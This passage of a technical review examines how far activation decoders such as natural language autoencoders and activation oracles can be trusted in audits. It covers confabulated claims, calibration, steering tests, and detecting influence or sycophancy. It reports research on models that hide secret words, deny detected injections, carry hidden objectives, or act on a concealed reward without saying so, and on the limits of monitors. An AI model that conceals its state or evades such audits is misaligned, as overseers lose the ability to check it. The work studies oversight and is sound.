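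A result from Shenoy and colleagues fits the same pattern. They applied their adapter to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter's output showed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never included the cipher. They point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models had never learned to write it.

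A concept can also reach a decoder without appearing in its answer. The oracles with blind spots in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* often failed to name one Taboo model's secret word but could still name others. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations identified the missing word far more often than chance. But in the oracle's later layers, the word became less and less likely to appear in the answer, and the oracle often confidently named something else. When the target model had two secret words, an oracle could miss one and find the other.

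These experiments used five secret words and one base model, and a probe may respond to signs of which target model produced the activations other than the secret word itself. Switching off part of the oracle's training in the middle layers made the right word more likely again, which is further evidence that this training caused the failure.

The concepts in this blind spot were ordinary nouns, and an oracle without the blind spot could often name them from the same kind of activations. An auditor could therefore reduce the risk by using more than one decoder and testing each on concepts known to be present. Neither precaution would help with information that no copy of the model can express, such as a trigger that nobody can put into words.

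### When descriptions beat the text

Qwen3-8B was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the documents themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the self-report view. If a decoder had the same limits as its target, the target should be able to report anything the decoder could. Bazzani and Mossing designed their latent-knowledge tests to look for exceptions. They chose facts that should help a model predict the next word but that it has probably not learned to discuss as an assistant.

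The tests used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

One possible explanation is that the verbalizer adds inferences of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of verbalizers compared with simpler tools such as probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions for the warm start, so the verbalizer may have learned from a stronger model to detect and comment on signs of an author's background or period.

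Suppose an activation encodes only an unusual use of articles, and the verbalizer writes that the author is a native Korean speaker. The description could be true of the author but wrong about what Qwen had represented. To test this, researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of descriptions from the text instead of the activations. If those descriptions were equally useful, the gain would come from the training and not from access to activations.

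The comparison also favored the descriptions because there were more of them. Qwen read each document once, but it received eight descriptions of each chosen activation, or 32 to 64 per document. A clue repeated in several descriptions would stand out, while random errors would tend to cancel out. The researchers tried 32 wordings of each question, but Qwen might still have done better with worked examples or some training on the task.

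Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the attributes from the text alone much better than Qwen did, so the documents contained enough information for a more capable model to infer them. Bazzani and Mossing warn that their tests don't carry over to models as capable as Opus. Opus did less well on blog authors' ages than on the other two attributes, so age may be harder to infer from writing.

A description of Qwen's activations could be useful to an auditor even if Opus could infer everything in it from the essay. Opus is the better tool for working out where the essay's author comes from, but its answer wouldn't show what Qwen has inferred about the author. The auditor needs to know what Qwen has inferred if they suspect that it treats some users differently.

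The results therefore count against the claim that a decoder can report only what its target can already report. They are compatible with the weaker claim that a decoder can report only what a copy of the target can learn to report. The introspection adapters also support the weaker claim, because a small amount of training greatly increased what those models reported about themselves.

### Refusing to tell and being unable to tell

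Even if decoding is a form of self-report, it can help when a model is able to report more than its ordinary answers show. The Qwen model that denied an injection had already detected it, and a different prompt changed many of its answers. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions of the same underlying models trained to avoid refusals did better.

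A decoder avoids part of this problem because the target model doesn't have to write the answer. If the target has learned to deny a secret, a decoder built from an earlier version won't have had that training. A verbalizer built from the suspect model itself may also start out denying it, but its later training rewards it for describing activations fully. Neither decoder is guaranteed to be honest, since each can learn its own habits about what to report, but either gives an auditor a second source that should be less likely to conceal the same things.

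Prompting and introspection adapters can also overcome a refusal, sometimes better than decoders. If an auditor compares the results and finds that a model denies a behavior that both its decoded activations and a trained self-report indicate, the model appears to be withholding information. This evidence is strongest when the two methods learned from different data, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake.

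A model's inability to report a trigger is harder to overcome than its unwillingness. If the model can recognize the trigger but has no representation of it in words, changing the prompt or removing the motive to conceal won't help it describe the trigger. Goel and colleagues suggest combining trained self-report with a search over possible inputs, since search methods have had some success at finding triggers. The model would not have to name the trigger, because its behavior would show when the search had found it.

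## How far a decoded statement can be trusted

Researchers can test a proposed trigger by giving it to the model and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Most decoded descriptions have no such test. A fluent, detailed description can include claims that the activation doesn't support, and the wording doesn't show which ones. Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, because readers can compare them with the transcript.

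### Which claims tend to be right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on general text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims, sort them by how specific they were, and check each against the text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share that was true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | 28% |
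| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the subject of the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage did not mention. Such errors are harder to spot than unrelated claims because they fit what the reader already knows about the text.

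Claims that recur across tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by decoding the last ten tokens of each text and checking whether the claims made at the final token had also appeared at earlier ones. In practice, they read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to details that recur. But recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because neighboring activations have much in common, and whatever caused the verbalizer's mistake at one token may cause it again at the next.

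These rates cover only claims about the input, because nobody can look up whether a model suspects a test or plans to deceive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, proposes using the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the error rate on the others. That seems a sensible precaution, but the error rate on claims about the model's processing is unknown, and they are not necessarily wrong more often because they are harder to check.

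### Good reconstruction without truth

NLA training penalizes the verbalizer for a false claim only if the claim makes the rebuilt vector worse. In the Carthage tests, reinforcement learning quickly removed an irrelevant sentence from the descriptions. The same researchers also tested what happens to false claims. They told Claude to write warm-start summaries that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

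They then trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on the false summaries and another on ordinary ones. Because nobody knows what the underlying computation really is, they called a claim plausible if it was true of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new texts.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
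| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

More than 99% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible at the end of training, but its descriptions could be used to rebuild the activations almost as well as the first NLA's. Even the ordinary NLA became less accurate during reinforcement learning, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' larger NLAs did not.

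Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when everything else was false, and the final token matters a lot to the reconstruction. The experiment used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made many more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, although a different model judged them. Larger NLAs may therefore be much more accurate, but you couldn't tell from the FVE alone.

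Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The method changes one claim in a description z to a false alternative and compares the two reconstruction scores:

dependence = r(z) − r(z with one claim changed)

The score r is 0 when the rebuilt vector is no closer to its own activation than to other activations, and 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the description's gist.

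The 2% figure is a lower bound, because this kind of test often misses information that the activation encodes. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist, so many facts may be missing from the activation. If so, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences would have to guess those facts.

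When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The pattern was too noisy for them to recommend the reconstructor as more than a weak check on individual claims.

A false claim can even help the reconstructor. Dingeto trained small NLAs on invented stories built from templates, where the correct content of every sentence was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed a private code in which the reconstruction depended on the verbalizer's false wording. An independently trained reconstructor could make little use of the same wording. Translation and paraphrasing tests would probably miss a code like this. The result shows that private codes can develop in toy models, but not that released NLAs contain them.

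### Telling a true description from a near miss

An auditor often has to choose between two similar accounts of what a model is doing. Kevin Denamganaï points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not require its descriptions to rule anything out. A description only has to make it possible to recover the activation it came from, and it can do this while being consistent with several incompatible accounts.

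To test this, Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA as a stand-in for the auditor. It turns a candidate description c into a vector, and the score is how closely that vector matches the real activation h in direction:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

This stand-in has two advantages over a human reader. Its score uses the activation itself, and it was trained to interpret descriptions alongside the verbalizer that generates them.

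The first test compared the verbalizer's description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. The second test compared the correct description with a copy in which one claim had been changed, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The correct description won only 60.2% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

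The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%. This interval is consistent with either no ability or a moderate ability to tell the two apart, but it makes a success rate as high as 80% very unlikely for this NLA. If the true rate is 60% and other conversations vary as much as these did, a study would need about 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from guessing.

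There is a little evidence that the ability to reject false claims is real. When Denamganaï swapped one word mechanically, without checking that the change made the statement false, the original won 48% to 51% of the time across six kinds of swap. Deliberately false claims were slightly easier to reject than these random changes, but the intervals overlap.

The wording of the rival descriptions doesn't explain the poor result. Having another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning typically moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation. Even so, light paraphrases increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, while a single false claim in the original wording increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

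The test could make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true, and verbalizers get many details wrong. If the edit replaced a claim that was already false, both versions were wrong on that point, and even a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer the original. Such cases would pull the result towards 50%.

All of the rivals also differed on facts about the conversation, such as whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright, which an auditor with the transcript could check by reading it. The test doesn't show whether descriptions do better or worse at separating two accounts of what the model intends.

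### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from a description can't confirm an explanation of it, even in principle. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation by the kind of text that produces it, while the added claim is about what the activation does. If the words are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim could be missing or false and the reconstruction score would be the same.

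The second part may also affect the reconstruction, but the score then depends on where the words move the vector, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld find support for this in the deletion test, where false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as expected if the score measures closeness.

The main evidence for trusting decoded descriptions is causal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, turned the edits into steering vectors, and used them to change a model's rhymes and its choice between odd and even numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out states that affect the output, but deny that this confirms the descriptions. They argue that a vector for "even numbers are penalized" might act much like an added instruction, even if the model held no belief about rewards beforehand.

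Their argument shows that the FVE should not be used as evidence for an explanation, but it does less to undermine the descriptions themselves. Replacing the word "rabbit" in a description changed the rhyme in the predicted way, which should not have happened if the word were irrelevant. This evidence comes from the steering experiment, though, and applies only to the descriptions that the researchers tested.

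Šekrst and Geld suggest making such tests routine. A researcher would edit the part of a description that gives the activation's role, then rebuild the vector. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for that part, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether its behavior matches the description. In the example above, removing the intention to soften bad news should make the reply blunter.

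Decoded statements are hardest to check where auditors most need to check them. Anyone can see whether a predicted rhyme appears in the model's output, but researchers know a model's hidden objective only when they planted it themselves. Steering can still test a prediction about the model's behavior, but several different internal states may lead to the same behavior.

### Vague and unstable answers

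Activation oracles can avoid errors by giving vague answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 33 problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic.

The specific answers were often wrong in the same way as NLA details. When Qwen was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle correctly mentioned arrangements but then discussed the letters in "BANANA". Jakkli and colleagues also took about 2,300 points where the model was about to change its line of reasoning and asked the oracle why. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases where a language model could work out the answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

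The phrasing of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles scored differently under different wordings, including an open question about why the assistant had answered as it did and a leading one about whether it had acted out of ethical concern. An auditor can guard against this by asking in several ways, including ways that suggest opposite answers, and giving little weight to an answer that changes with the wording.

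### Confidence and agreement across samples

An oracle's answers would be more useful with a reliable measure of confidence. Bauer and colleagues tried asking the same question ten times with some randomness and keeping the answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. On Taboo models, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time, but the method kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases. By these figures, the method discarded roughly six in ten of the cases the oracle would have got right.

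*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, by Federico Torrielli and colleagues, examines whether such agreement can be read as a probability. A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers compared five measures on four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle had to name the secret words of 20 Taboo models, with 6,000 cases per measure.

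The table shows the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
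| Agreement across 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number the oracle writes, from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scores for all 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' written confidence scores were useless for judging whether their answers were right. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher scores on average when it was wrong. In one pair of examples, the Qwen oracle wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while confidence based on agreement across samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

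Scoring each of the 20 possible words worked best and also made the oracles more accurate. Almost all of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real word. When restricted to the 20 candidates, the oracle chose correctly in a third to half of these cases. The activations and the oracle together therefore held more information than the written answer showed.

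Few auditors will have a list of candidates that they know includes the truth. For auditors without one, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by agreement across sampled answers. The best amount of sampling randomness varied between oracles, and five known secret words were enough to set it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective also lacks labeled examples, so the researchers suggest using confidence only to decide which answers to examine first.

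Agreement across samples measures how consistently the oracle answers, not whether the answer came from the activation. An oracle that predicts 10 for every arithmetic problem would be consistent but wrong. Taboo largely avoids this problem because general knowledge gives the oracle no reason to favor the right word. The 94.3% precision on Taboo may therefore not carry over to questions where the oracle has a plausible default answer.

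Oracles may also be able to report how confident the target model is. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in one informal test, in which Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as low-confidence, and two of them were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well, so they did not pursue the idea.

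### Rewarding true claims about the text

The most direct way to reduce confabulation is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way, then for 50 more with an extra reward from a language model that could see the text, which rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalized claims the text contradicted. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, and most other test scores didn't clearly fall.

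When Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are unlikely to be false. Even the short version made the NLA worse at naming concepts that researchers had injected by steering, possibly because an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge that reads only the text may mark a mention of it as wrong. An auditor would not want the reward to suppress accurate reports of concepts that are not in the text.

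### Preference training on recovered text

AVPO, the decoder that rebuilds the source text before answering questions from it, learns from pairs of better and worse versions of each text. Zhao and colleagues rank the versions with a score that has three parts:

R = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

G measures whether a reader could answer a question about the gist from the rebuilt text, and D does the same for a detail. A compares the names and numbers in the original and rebuilt texts, penalizing both missing and invented ones. A is useful for detecting confabulation because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The weights λ sum to 1.

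The table shows the results for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. UAV, a decoder trained to answer questions directly, was the strongest existing method in the comparison.

| Decoder | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| UAV, using Llama | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO using Llama, before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| AVPO using Llama, after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |
| AVPO using Qwen3-4B, before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 |
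| AVPO using Qwen3-4B, after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the better versions helped very little, so the decoder apparently also needed to learn what to avoid. On clinical summaries, which were unlike its training texts, AVPO invented patients' names far less often than decoders trained to answer questions.

All three parts of the score compare the rebuilt text with the original. AVPO can therefore show that an activation still contains a name or a date. But even a perfect reconstruction of the input would leave out anything the target model had inferred that the input didn't state.

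### Training the target so that its state is decodable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate audit found that individual claims had not improved. The verbalizer had learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised the reward. If the activation doesn't contain the facts, no change to the verbalizer can recover them.

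Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During training, small linear classifiers read an activation and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which of a set of words it contains. Their loss, multiplied by a weight w, joins the ordinary language-modeling loss:

L = L_language + w · L_classifiers

The model then has to keep those facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Dingeto discards the original classifiers and trains new ones for every test, to make sure that other classifiers can read the facts too.

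On the invented stories, verbalizers trained on the modified models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, where new verbalizers were right about the chosen content 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for the unmodified model. The increase in language-modeling loss was indistinguishable from zero with 64 chosen words but clear with 512.

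The probes were more useful than the verbalizer's sentences. A probe on the modified Pythia scored a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also had an adversary rewrite descriptions to include lies while still scoring well on reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have incurred. The probe still separated lies from true claims 95% of the time on the modified model, but only 51% of the time on the unmodified one, which is about chance.

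An auditor can use this check only on content the developer chose before training, and only if the developer is willing to alter the target model. Dingeto's largest test used a 160-million-parameter model and facts about which words a text contains. A developer could in principle choose content closer to the model's reasoning, but would need correct labels for it during training. Even then, a successful probe would not show that the model used the information to reach its answer.

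## Whether decoders state the rule behind a decision

A decoded sentence can describe an activation accurately without explaining the model's decision. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns min plus a random whole number below max, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses.

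A decoder could produce three kinds of description. "The model is thinking of a random integer between min and max" describes something the model represents. "The parameter names led the model to this range" describes what influenced this output, and it is true only if changing the names changes the output. "The model infers a function's range from its parameter names" states a general rule, which also predicts what Gemma will do with other functions. Gemma's behavior fit this rule, since names like "upper" and "lower" triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

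One way to test a stated rule is to see whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to new inputs. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation is precise if the model's answers match such expectations. When GPT-4 and other models explained their own answers, the explanations had low precision. Plausible explanations were no more precise than implausible ones, so a decoded rule that sounds right still needs testing.

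Decoders have mostly succeeded at showing what a model represents, such as a secret word or a suspicion of being tested. Evidence that these representations influence the model's decisions comes mainly from steering and from a few cases that researchers confirmed by other means. The auditing game comes closest to recovering a general rule, because the hidden motive explained dozens of quirks. But the model had been trained on documents describing those quirks, so it had already learned the words for them.

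### Steering with edited descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor, AR, turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation h at the line break:

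Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The added vector is always α times as long as h. Subtracting one rebuilt vector from the other removes much of what they have in common, including errors that affect both.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

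The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula. They averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions, added the average at that token alone, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not by itself produce an odd number, so the edit seems to have changed something the model uses to choose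 its number.

This result is fragile. The share of even answers depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt, and how the computer carried out the calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public API.

A successful edit shows that the changed words correspond to a direction that affects the output in the expected way. It does not confirm the rest of the description. The couplet description, for example, also quoted a line about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt. A successful edit also does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that the vector may have acted like an added instruction. A useful control would be to remove the reward formula, ask for an even number and add the same vector. If the model switched to odd numbers, the vector's effect would not depend on any computation about rewards.

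### Causes confirmed by other evidence

The best outside confirmation of a decoded explanation came when researchers found the half-translated training examples behind Claude's replies in Russian and other languages. The NLA descriptions gave only the user's supposed first language, and the researchers came up with the causal hypothesis. Retraining the model without those examples would test the explanation more directly.

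The evidence from the rigged calculator case concerns what influenced a single output. The attribution graphs that supported the NLA's account contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while the model read the problem, and another for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. The 91 feature contributed more to the final answer.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed to such discoveries. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper without giving the causes, and asked two Claude models for their top five hypotheses about each cause. Both models predate the paper, so they could not have memorized its findings. In the fourth behavior, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer to a maths problem, although its own working led to the right one, because it had memorized the problem with the wrong answer. The table shows how often, in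 ten attempts, the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

| Behavior | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

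Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor also can't tell from a list of guesses which one is right. A decoder could still be valuable if it helped the auditor choose between them, and the tests below mostly measure whether it can.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which the transcript doesn't reveal what influenced the model. Qwen3-8B read 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. The researchers kept the cases where Qwen answered the last question wrongly, and asked that question again without the misleading square. The square had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer.

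The test set had 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty. A language model read an NLA description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labeled descriptions from other cases, and estimated the probability that the hint had changed the answer. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen influenced case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

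The score leveled off early in NLA training, and none of the improvements to the NLA clearly raised it, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The choice of token may matter too, because Qwen processes the square before it answers, so the activation there may not yet reflect whether the hint will determine the answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood ran a similar test on opinion questions, using released NLAs for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Each model answered a question once normally and once with some pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the favored option. Sood then trained a simple classifier to predict three facts from the words in the NLA descriptions, and tested it only on questions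 it had not been trained on.

| Fact to recover, on survey questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which option the pressure favored | 0.81–0.92 |
| Which option the model chose | 0.98 or higher |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The descriptions showed the pressure on the model and its answer, but barely showed whether the pressure had caused the answer. In two cases that Sood examined further, the model's answer alone was about as good as the full description at predicting whether the model had been swayed. On an easier dataset, which had only 32 distinct claims and in which the model was swayed much more often, the score was 0.83 to 0.92.

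A probe on the same activations predicted swaying better than the descriptions did, scoring 0.86 in the case where they scored 0.58. So the activations contained predictive information that the NLA left out, but this information need not be a representation of having been swayed. A model is easier to sway when it has no strong opinion, and the probe may have detected the lack of one. In this case, even the text of the question predicted swaying slightly better than the NLA description did.

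Sood also added to the descriptions a sentence stating whether the pressure had changed the model's answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, which fits Sood's hypothesis that NLA training never rewards reporting the link between the pressure and the answer. The reconstructor may also have ignored the sentence because it had seen few like it in training.

Part of the failure in such tests can come from the judge. Sood planted a distinctive word in every description of a swayed answer and asked a language model to pick the swayed description from each pair. The model was right 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, although noticing the word would have given it a perfect score. Bazzani and Mossing's judge had labeled examples to learn from, which should have made patterns easier to find. Still, a low score from any judge is weak evidence that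 a description contains nothing useful.

### Sycophancy and changes of reasoning

Activation oracles can answer a direct question about influence, so they might do better than NLAs. Jakkli and colleagues collected prompts on which Qwen3-32B changed its answer to match the user's stated preference without mentioning that preference in its reasoning. They asked an oracle whether the user had influenced the answer on ten prompts with the preference and ten without. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply.

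In a later sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the original kind of oracle scored 0.83. They attribute part of the earlier poor results to Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "no". This bias can explain the earlier score of 0.60 only if that score came from plain yes-or-no answers, since such a bias does not affect an AUROC based on probabilities. The earlier test also had only 20 cases, so its result is imprecise.

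In the earlier test, the user's preference appeared in all of the sycophantic prompts and none of the others, so even a high score could have come from detecting the preference rather than its influence on the answer. A stricter test would include the preference in every prompt and ask the oracle to separate the cases where the preference changed the answer from those where it didn't, as Bazzani and Mossing did with hints.

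The same difficulty arises when a model changes its reasoning. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen was about to reconsider, only about 5% of its answers were correct, specific and impossible to work out from the preceding text. To find out what the oracle relied on, they inserted a different mistake into Qwen's earlier reasoning but gave the oracle activations from the same final tokens.

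For example, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers rewrote this step to check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebra to digits, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens that the oracle read. In 15 edited cases, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from that position. The oracle had read information from the context, but there is no sign that it had identified Qwen's reason for reconsidering.

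### Arithmetic without written steps

When a model solves a problem without writing any steps, a decoder can't copy the steps from the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 maths problems with just a number, then used an NLA to decode the activation immediately before the answer. A language model checked whether any of the NLA's five descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. This check shows whether the NLA names a suitable method, but it doesn't establish that Qwen used that method.

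They note that their test resembles one by Hu and Greenblatt, who used about 900 competition problems and NLAs for three open-weight models. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Before a correct answer, 76% of the descriptions contained at least hints of steps that could have led to it, but only 16% contained anything like a coherent line of reasoning. Before a wrong answer, 14% contained such hints, and one of 78 was coherent.

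If the NLA were decoding the steps Gemma took, its descriptions should also include the steps behind wrong answers, unless Gemma was guessing. The same pattern would arise if the verbalizer recovered the problem and the likely answer and then made up a solution, because it is easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer than to a wrong one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten descriptions from the problem text alone, the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from the best of them about as well as from the NLA's own description. A single invented description usually did worse.

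The NLA description seemed to explain one of Gemma's wrong answers. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned a search for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes some tests for primes, and 561 is one. When Hu and Greenblatt edited the description to mention powers of two with composite neighbors and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

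Edits of this kind corrected 11 of 65 promising cases, but vectors taken from the edits for other problems corrected 10 of the same 65. Most of the corrections probably came from disturbing the activation, not from removing the particular mistake in the description. Researchers who test an explanation by editing descriptions should compare their edits with edits from unrelated cases as well as with random vectors.

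### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues ran the most direct large test of whether decoders help explain decisions. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on real user prompts, finds surprising behaviors such as Gemma's error with randomNum, and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find the cause. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each version of the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs.

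This produces claims with known answers. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was no more than 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent chose to test each one. A second agent then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

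The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and the NLA made Gemini perform much worse. With Opus as the agent, the result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for different numbers of tool calls and tokens. Another Claude model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

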